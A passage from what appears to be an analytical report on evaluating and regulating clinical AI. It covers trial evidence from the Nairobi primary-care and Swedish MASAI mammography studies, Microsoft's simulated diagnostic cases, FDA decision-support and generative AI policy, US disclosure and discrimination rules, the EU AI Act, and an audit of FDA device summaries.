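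Retrospective tests are cheap and can include hundreds of thousands of patients, but they are easy to get wrong. Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, warn of data leakage, in which information from the test patients reaches the model during development. For example, if a developer fills in missing lactate results with an average over all patients, including those in the test set, the training data will contain some information about the test patients. Leakage is worse if scans from one patient are in both the training set and the test set. Many diagnostic studies still depend on limited retrospective tests and a single summary measure, according to Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*.

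External validation removes some of these errors, but no clinician acts on the system's output in external validation. Basile and colleagues conclude that observational data cannot establish clinical utility and that a randomised trial is the best test of it. An early live evaluation comes between external validation and a randomised trial, often after a silent trial. In the live evaluation, a small number of staff use the system on real patients while researchers record what goes wrong.

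Follow-up after adoption can include far more patients than a trial, but makes it harder to tell what caused a change. In a German study of mammography published in 2025, Eisemann and colleagues followed 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not. But the radiologists could choose when to use AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the analysis did not fully correct for.

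### Reporting guidelines and quality tools

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a paper should tell its readers. The right one depends on the study:

| Type of study | Guideline | Examples of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or testing a prediction model | TRIPOD+AI | Source of the data, handling of missing values, calibration, fairness |
| Testing a language model | TRIPOD-LLM | Model version, prompts, how people graded the answers |
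| Measuring diagnostic accuracy | STARD-AI | Who labelled the data and how, results on outside data |
| Early live evaluation | DECIDE-AI | Who used the system, how it fitted their work, errors and harms |
| Planning a trial | SPIRIT-AI | The protocol, including the outcome that will decide the result |
| Reporting a finished trial | CONSORT-AI | Software version, handling of poor inputs, analysis of errors |

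A study may need more than one reporting guideline. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (Barioni, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) notes that many studies of dental and facial scans combine diagnosis with prediction. It also cautions that reporting guidelines, quality tools and general principles such as FUTURE-AI are not interchangeable. None of the guidelines in the table is specifically for long-term follow-up after a system is adopted.

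With PROBAST+AI, an assessor answers questions about a prediction study's patients, predictors, outcomes and analysis, then judges how likely the study's methods are to have distorted its results. STANDING Together recommends that people who assemble health datasets document which groups are included and which are missing, and that developers check how their models perform in groups at risk of harm.

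A paper can follow a reporting guideline and still describe a bad study, so following one does not show that a system is good. Suppose a paper on a sepsis model states openly that its labels came from billing codes and that the evaluation counted scores produced after doctors had ordered antibiotics. An assessor using PROBAST+AI should still judge the study to have a high risk of bias. When the risk of bias is low, readers can believe the result, but the result may be that the model works badly, as in the 2021 test of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan.

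Audits have found problems with both reporting and quality. Plana and colleagues (2022) reviewed 41 randomised trials of machine learning and found none that met every item of CONSORT-AI. In a later review of 65 trials, Martindale and colleagues (2024) found that the typical trial reported 90% of the items, though only ten trials mentioned using the guideline. Both findings can hold because a trial can report most items and still omit one. Trials often omitted the software version, without which a hospital cannot tell whether a trial tested the product it is buying.

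Study quality may be the bigger problem. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2021) applied the original PROBAST to 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019 and rated 87% of the analyses at high risk of bias. Newer studies may be better, but a hospital should not assume that a published result is reliable.

### A tool that checks clinicians' work in Nairobi

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior doctor to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a serious one. The officer can ignore the signal.

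Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her catch a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The story shows that the tool can help, but not how often. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits at the same clinics found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with a nearly identical tool, but no significant difference between the groups in how many patients felt better at follow-up.

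Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patients' outcomes in a randomised trial at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and analysed 9,347 patients. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learns something from the tool would still know it when treating the next patient.

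Randomising officers makes a trial less precise, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per officer and ρ measuring that similarity, the loss is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The researchers planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5. At that value, 9,000 patients provide as much information as 6,000 would if the researchers had randomised each patient separately. An intracluster correlation (ρ) of only 0.006 would cause this loss.

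The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. An odds ratio below 1 means that an outcome was less common with the tool:

| Outcome | With the tool | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
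| Death or hospital admission | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic decision in patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

The tool did not significantly reduce treatment failure. The estimates range from 13 fewer to 1 more failure per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

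Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.08), but adjusting for clinic and officer reversed the difference. The split of patients between the two groups varied widely by clinic. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the unadjusted comparison is misleading. The adjustment is reasonable, and the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but a result that depends this much on adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

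The improvement in the notes is also hard to interpret. Six family doctors reviewed the outcomes and rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into those notes, so the improvement may partly reflect GPT-4o's writing rather than a change in care. The trial found no improvement in antibiotic decisions or in the treatment of high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

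The usability results were mostly good. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, patients were equally satisfied, and the model cost about four US cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. Officers followed it fully in only 20% and partly in 57%, and the reviewers thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72%. The tool may therefore have helped less than it could have because officers relied on it too little.

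Reviewers did not attribute any serious harm to the tool, but 31 deaths and admissions are too few to establish safety. The interval for that outcome ranges from a large reduction in the odds to nearly double the odds. The clinics were also urban and already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool may have had less to improve than elsewhere. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study.

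### Mammography screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace some of the work of radiologists who read screening mammograms. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored every mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

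An interval cancer is one that appears after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Interval cancers were the main outcome because they show what screening missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results. The table combines them with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

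| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The MASAI trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers, although news reports described this as a 12% reduction. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by less than a set margin. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the interval had to be below 1.20, and at 1.18 it narrowly met that requirement.

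That result is still useful because AI-supported reading also reduced radiologists' reading workload, by 44% according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A screening programme short of radiologists could reasonably adopt a method that saves this much work and is probably not much worse at preventing interval cancers, and may be better.

The higher sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems, because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening (interval cancers). Sensitivity is the share of all recorded cancers that screening found, so it rises with each extra cancer found, even if that cancer would not have appeared before the next screening. Even with the same 93 interval cancers as the comparison group, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of 338 out of 431, or 78%. Some of the extra cancers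 may be dangerous ones that radiologists caught early, while others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Results from later screening rounds could help to distinguish the two.

MASAI provides evidence of trustworthiness and usability in Swedish screening, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The improvement in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, which is some evidence of fairness. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so the trial provides no evidence of fairness across racial or ethnic groups. The trial also cannot show whether the marks on the images helped, because the AI group received the marks and the new reading rule together.

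### Microsoft's simulated cases

Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, tested a system called MAI-DxO on simulated cases. The system starts with limited information, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. This is closer to a doctor's work than answering a question that already contains all the findings. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the share of correct diagnoses:

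| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a system that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases and 1.7 times as accurate on typical ones. The study is strong evidence that the system can work out a difficult diagnosis from written information. However, it compared the system with individual physicians, whereas a hospital would normally send such difficult patients to specialists, who often work in teams.

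A simulation does not test most of the clinical encounter. Real patients forget symptoms, contradict themselves and may refuse a test. Someone has to examine them, and a test result can arrive late or be wrong. Journals choose cases because they are unusual, so success on them does not show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. A cheaper version of the system was right in 81% of the complex cases, but the study used estimated test costs, not actual hospital costs.

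The simulation also does not show whether a doctor would accept the system's correct diagnoses and reject its wrong ones. It therefore provides evidence about one part of trustworthiness, but little about usability, fairness or whether explanations help. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. That study would test the system on real histories, but showing a benefit to patients would still require a trial.

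### Why better accuracy may not improve outcomes

A correct output helps a patient only if the clinician would otherwise have been wrong, the clinician accepts it, and the correction changes the patient's outcome. Suppose clinicians would make the wrong diagnosis in 100 of 1,000 visits. A system gives the right one in 80 of those, and the clinicians accept it in half, or 40. The correction makes a difference to a quarter of these patients, because the rest would have recovered anyway or have a disease that treatment cannot change. The system then helps 10 patients in 1,000 visits, before subtracting any harm from wrong advice.

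If the system gave the right diagnosis in 90 of the 100 visits instead of 80, it would help about 11 patients instead of 10. If clinicians instead accepted its correct advice three-quarters of the time rather than half, it would help 15. Past a certain level of accuracy, a hospital may gain more from training clinicians or improving the screen than from improving the model.

Benefits to patients are especially hard to detect in primary care. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers on the Nairobi trial, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients have conditions that get better by themselves. Even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may therefore change few outcomes.

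The Nairobi trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but its estimate was only five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or a fall from 2% to about 1.5%. Detecting a fall that small would require roughly 32,000 patients, assuming the same design effect and the usual 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000, according to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues describe.

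Few developers can afford trials of that size, so they measure decisions or the quality of notes instead. These measures are good evidence if earlier research has linked them to patients' health. For example, treating high blood pressure is known to prevent strokes, so a trial that showed more patients starting treatment would not need to count strokes. With the tool, 17% of patients in Nairobi with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment, compared with 24% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A doctor's rating of the notes has a much weaker link to patients' health.

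### Systems that change during a study

Trials take years, and developers update their software in the meantime. Women joined MASAI in 2021 and 2022, and the final results appeared in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara. A hospital that buys Transpara now will probably get a later version. The Nairobi trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released newer models before the results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for that time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

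Researchers can test one version of the software throughout a trial, which gives a clear result, but that version may soon be obsolete. If they allow updates, the result can be an average across versions that doesn't accurately describe any of them. For example, if the first version has no effect and the second prevents 20% of treatment failures, a trial that switches halfway will show a reduction of about 10%.

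If a system is updated during a randomised trial, researchers can compare the two groups separately before and after the update, provided both groups recruit patients throughout. Each comparison is fair because its patients were treated in the same period, but with half the patients, its confidence interval is about 1.4 times as wide. Researchers need to record which version each patient's clinician used and decide beforehand which updates to allow.

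A full trial of every update is impractical, so a hospital has to judge whether the earlier trial's result still applies. It can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and have clinicians review those where the output differs. The earlier trial is still relevant if the new version changes 1% of outputs and most of the changes are corrections, but the hospital needs a new live evaluation if 20% of outputs change, or if the screen and the workflow have also changed.

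Newer models will not necessarily produce better outcomes. In Nairobi, most of the advice behind red alerts was already good, but officers often did not follow it fully. A better model might catch problems that GPT-4o did not flag, but it would not by itself make officers act on the alerts.

### Evidence for and against each criterion

A system can meet all four criteria and still not improve patients' health, so a claim of clinical benefit needs its own evidence, preferably from a trial. For the criteria themselves, a hospital can look for the following:

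| Criterion | Evidence that would count for it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Good calibration and net benefit at several different hospitals and on the hospital's own recent patients, with stable results on retesting | Performance drops sharply on local patients, or once the test excludes scores from after staff began treatment |
| Explainability | The explanation changes when the model's reasons change, and clinicians who see it reject more wrong outputs than those who see the output alone | The explanation stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights, or makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong outputs |
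| Usability | In live use, staff act on correct advice, reject wrong advice and finish their work without unacceptable delay | Staff ignore most correct alerts, or make worse decisions with the system than without it |
| Fairness | Every group has enough cases to test, and the system meets the minimum standard in each, judged by labels that do not depend on access to care | Patients in one group have to be sicker than others to get the same score, or the system falls below the minimum for that group |

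## What regulators require and what public records disclose

A vendor can sell some clinical software in the United States without showing any regulator that it works. Its obligations depend on whether the law counts the product as a medical device, which broadly means something its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, explains how it interprets the exclusion. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria, which the law firm Covington sets out:

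1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern in a signal such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

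The chest X-ray reader fails the first criterion, so it is a device. A symptom checker for patients fails the third. A sepsis alert probably fails the fourth, because the FDA holds that a professional may be unable to review a recommendation independently when the decision is time-critical. The agency has not defined "time-critical", but it would be hard to exclude sepsis.

Manufacturers need the FDA's permission to sell most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. They can show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (the 510(k) route), ask the agency to classify a new type of low- or moderate-risk device (De Novo), or submit the fuller evidence that high-risk devices require (premarket approval).

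### Explanation as a legal dividing line

Under the fourth criterion, whether the FDA regulates a product depends on a form of explainability. A simple points score can meet the criterion easily because a doctor can redo the sum. A neural network with hundreds of inputs meets it less easily, so its vendor has a commercial reason to add an explanation.

The criterion concerns what the maker intends, and a maker can intend doctors to review recommendations without testing whether they catch the wrong ones. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians followed a biased model even when heatmaps revealed its fault. A hospital should therefore not assume that software the FDA does not regulate is safe because staff can check it, and needs evidence that they do.

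According to Covington, the FDA also wants the screen to show what matters to the decision without overloading the reader, and wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. The guidance does not explain how a proprietary model could meet the requirement on sources. A model trained on a million patient records may be accurate, but the rule it applies does not appear in any guideline.

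### What the January guidance relaxed

The new guidance replaced a version from 2022 that critics considered stricter than Congress had intended. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) describes the changes in detail:

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation instead of a list | Makes the software a device | Still does, but the FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
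| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third criterion | Count against the software mainly under the fourth |
| Repeated measurements | Frequent sampling could make them a "pattern" | Routine vital signs from separate visits are generally not a pattern by themselves |
| Explaining a recommendation | Describe the inputs, the logic or methods, the datasets and the validation | A description of the general approach may be enough |

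Under the first change, software can recommend one specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA has chosen not to enforce the rule here, but it has not changed its reading of the law and could reverse that choice without Congress. It has not said who decides that only one option is appropriate.

Little experimental evidence showed that requiring a list of options protected against over-reliance. In the 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, 228 physicians chose treatments for complex sepsis cases. Those who saw several options showed no sign of thinking more for themselves than those who saw a single recommendation.

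The looser wording on explanations is more worrying. A vendor can accurately describe a model's general approach without telling a doctor why it flagged a particular patient, which she needs to know to disagree with the alert. But a full account of a complex model's methods would not help most doctors much either, so the old wording may have led to longer documents without better review.

The guidance does not address AI specifically, so it does not settle how the FDA will treat a chatbot that answers doctors' questions. Covington notes, however, that the agency has previously treated some software that helps with clinical documentation as administrative support.

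### The discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper. According to the agency's web page, the paper is not guidance, proposes no change of policy, and does not settle whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

The FDA is considering a new approach to regulating generative AI devices because, in its view, they may have too many possible inputs and outputs for testing on a representative sample to be feasible (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A sepsis score takes a fixed list of inputs and returns a number, whereas a doctor can ask a generative AI assistant any question.

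*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging the risk of each software function on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, with four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

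Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports the FDA paper's examples of how risk varies. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain is high risk, even though the software only supplies information. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed strep infection is less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the risk of advice that directs an action. Sending everyone to the emergency department also counts as an error, so software cannot score well on safety that way.

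Makers would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it, in two stages that resemble the training and licensing of doctors. Benchmarking comes first and covers up to ten elements, depending on the product. Most correspond to criteria in Cutillo and colleagues' white paper:

- **Trustworthiness:** clinical knowledge, calculation of doses, recognition of emergencies, and stable answers when someone rewords or repeats a question
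- **Usability:** clear communication, including whether users defer to the device too readily
- **Fairness:** performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy

None of the ten proposed elements covers whether a device's explanations are faithful, even though explainability can decide whether a product is subject to device regulation. This is a serious omission, given the evidence that language models' stated reasoning often does not determine their answers.

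The second stage, clinical confirmation, could be a test on data from past patients, a silent trial, consultations with actors, review by clinicians or a prospective study. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not specify how much evidence its framework would require for each region of the grid, how the grid relates to the three existing device classes, or which generative products count as devices.

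### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would benefit from lower costs before launch, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before sale tests one frozen version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The argument has some merit because models' performance declines over time and vendors update them.

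But monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it. At the invented hospital, a CUSUM chart needed about 110 sepsis cases to detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, by which time the model would have missed about 11 more cases than expected. The chart also needs a reliable starting value. If the evidence before sale is too weak to establish that sensitivity was ever 60%, nobody can tell whether the model has declined or was always worse than its maker thought. Accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards is easiest to defend for low-risk functions whose errors come to light quickly.

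Lenz points out that the FDA has suggested such an exchange for other devices before and has been reluctant to make it in practice.

The company that supplies a device's underlying language model may change the model without involving the device maker. The FDA suggests that suppliers could voluntarily describe their models in a confidential file, which device makers could cite with permission. A supplier has limited reason to volunteer unflattering details, so a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes would probably protect a hospital better.

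### What the comments disagree about

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. One dispute concerns what the two axes are for. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports using them to decide how much evidence a product needs, but not to decide its legal class or route to market. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two manufacturers could otherwise place similar products differently. It also fears that a sharp line on the grid would lead companies to design products that fall just on the easier side.

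The Chamber also objects to testing for "competency" because, it argues, the word implies general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks under the conditions of intended use. This is sensible, since a model that diagnoses well may still calculate doses badly. But testing only the intended tasks would not show how the software behaves when a conversation moves beyond them, which is likely with open-ended software.

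People also disagree about who should answer for mistakes. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. This reasoning applies well to a model's design and training, but less well to its performance at a particular hospital. A workable division would make the developer responsible for the product and for supplying the means to test it, and the hospital responsible for testing it locally and acting on the results.

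*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, which represents device companies, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new regulatory pathways. In an earlier letter, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that device rules did not yet fully account for bias, invented output and drift.

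Formal rules are some way off. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include drafting guidance on generative AI and finalising its 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their life. MedTech Dive reports that no regulated generative device is on the market, but Innolitics describes a product called UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The sources may disagree partly because UpDoc's language model only handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical content.

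### US rules on disclosure and discrimination

Software that is not a medical device has no FDA summary. A separate federal rule, HTI-1 of 2024, partly fills this gap by requiring makers of federally certified health-record software to let users see 31 items of information about each predictive model they supply. The items include the model's intended use, its training data, how the developer tested validity and fairness, and whether anyone has tested it on outside data. The rule sets no minimum performance, so a vendor can comply by disclosing poor results. It also does not cover a model that a hospital buys from another company and connects itself.

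The requirement took effect in January 2025. That December ASTP, the office that wrote it, proposed removing it to reduce the burden on developers. It remains binding unless a final rule repeals it, so a hospital should check its status before relying on it. Putting the same 31 items in the purchase contract is safer, because a change in federal policy cannot remove them from the contract.

The rule on discrimination applies to hospitals rather than vendors. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every US hospital. A 2024 regulation applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", whether or not they use AI, so a printed formula that adjusts lung function for race also counts. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin,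 sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

A hospital that searched its tools for sensitive inputs, as this duty requires, would not have found the cost-based program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because race was not among its inputs. The regulation's general ban on discrimination would still apply to the program. The regulation does not prohibit using race as an input.

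In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity. The ruling narrows what counts as sex discrimination but leaves in place the duty to examine tools. Later federal action could change this regulation, as it could the disclosure rule, so a hospital's lawyers should confirm the current text.

### The EU AI Act and device law

European law classifies a medical AI system as high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, that needs approval from a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that EU governments authorise to assess products. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such approval under the EU's device regulation, so most clinical machine-learning systems count as high-risk.

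*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) matches the Act's main duties to the principles of FUTURE-AI, the guideline by Lekadir and colleagues. Developers must manage their data and check it for bias (Article 10), have the system log events automatically (Article 12), and make it clear enough for users to understand and use its output (Article 13). They must also design it for human oversight (Article 14) and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Hospitals must, among other duties, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

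In the United States, software may fall outside device regulation if a doctor can review its recommendations, whereas in the EU, regulated software must produce output that users can understand. Neither system specifies how to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and the EU's AI Act sets no minimum sensitivity or maximum performance gap between groups.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. For a separate list of uses, they start on 2 December 2027. That list includes emergency patient triage and decisions on eligibility for public health services, so the earlier date may apply to some hospital software. A system already on the market before the date that applies to it generally comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly.

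Device law applies in the meantime. Once the AI Act's duties begin, the notified body is meant to check compliance with both them and the device requirements in one assessment, so that a manufacturer does not need two approvals. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would apply to them only through device law. That would simplify compliance for manufacturers, but the protection would depend on how much of the Act was incorporated into device law.

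### Standards, accreditation and industry schemes

Standards turn general duties into procedures that someone can check. What a certificate is worth depends on what the standard covers and who did the checking:

| Scheme | What it covers | Who writes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | Quality management at a device company | International committee | Certification bodies, and regulators when they inspect |
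| ISO 14971 | Managing the risks of a device | International committee | Regulators or notified bodies reviewing the device |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | International committee | Certification bodies that the organisation pays |
| BS 30440 | Validation of AI products for healthcare | BSI, the British standards body | Auditors |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Finding and managing risks of AI in any field | NIST, a US federal agency | Nobody, as it is voluntary |
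| Blueprint of the Coalition for Health AI | What trustworthy AI in healthcare requires | Hospitals, universities and companies | Nobody in 2023, though it proposed assurance laboratories |
| Guidance on responsible use of AI | How hospitals govern and monitor AI | The Joint Commission with the Coalition for Health AI | Voluntary certification planned |

A vendor may advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that its sepsis score is trustworthy. The certificate shows that the company has policies, assigned responsibilities and reviews, but not how many sepsis cases the score catches. BS 30440 is closer to what a hospital needs because it covers the product and the evidence for it, but as a national standard, it has limited influence abroad.

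The Coalition for Health AI's *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare* (2023) adapts the NIST framework to medicine. It calls an algorithm useful only if it is valid, reliable, testable, usable and beneficial, and it acknowledges that explanations can make a system harder to use. The participants included Google, Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health, and federal agencies observed. The group understands the practical difficulties, but some members sell products that its standards would cover, so the scheme would need independent laboratories to do the checking to have much credibility.

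The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, could have more effect because hospitals already prepare for its inspections. Its September 2025 guidance covers topics such as governance, local monitoring, bias and safety incident reporting, but it was not a condition of accreditation when published. Inspectors can check that a hospital has a monitoring plan much more easily than they can judge whether the plan would detect a failing model.

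### What the FDA's public summaries disclose

When the FDA allows a device to be sold, it publishes the manufacturer's summary of the supporting evidence. Salih and colleagues collected 1,105 such summaries for AI devices from 2021 to 2025. They searched the summaries for terms such as "fairness" and "robustness", then read the matching passages to decide whether each contained real evidence on any of the six FUTURE-AI principles. They excluded 586 summaries that lacked relevant evidence and analysed the other 519.

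Because of that exclusion, the published percentages make disclosure look about twice as common as it was. The last column divides the same counts by all 1,105 summaries:

| Principle | Summaries with evidence | Share of the 519 analysed | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
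| Traceability | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

No summary contained evidence on all six principles, and only three covered five. Another 128 of the 519 had no evidence on any principle. With the 586 excluded earlier, that makes 714 of the 1,105, or 65%.

A company may have tested its device in several ethnic groups without mentioning it in the public summary. Manufacturers also give the FDA confidential documents, which Salih and colleagues could not examine. Their study measures what a hospital can learn from the public record, which is very little for most devices. Similarly, an earlier review they cite found that only 3.6% of 692 AI devices had summaries that reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the validation data.

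The figures can also overstate the evidence. A summary scored positively for usability if it described usability testing, but much of this evidence was compliance with general standards such as IEC 62366-1, which does not specifically require tests in which the system gives wrong advice. A heatmap was enough for a positive explainability score, whether or not anyone had tested its faithfulness. One of the researchers, Karim Lekadir, also led the FUTURE-AI guideline, so the study measures manufacturers against a standard that he helped write and that the FDA does not require them to follow.

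Among the analysed summaries, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. Manufacturers may have tested usability less or stopped describing the tests. The share covering at least three principles did not change significantly.

Salih and colleagues recommend a standard section on trustworthiness in every public summary. Until the FDA requires one, a hospital has to ask the vendor for unpublished test results, including those for each patient group, and the software version that produced them. A vendor that gave the FDA this evidence can show it to the hospital under a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses, the hospital has a reason to consider other vendors.
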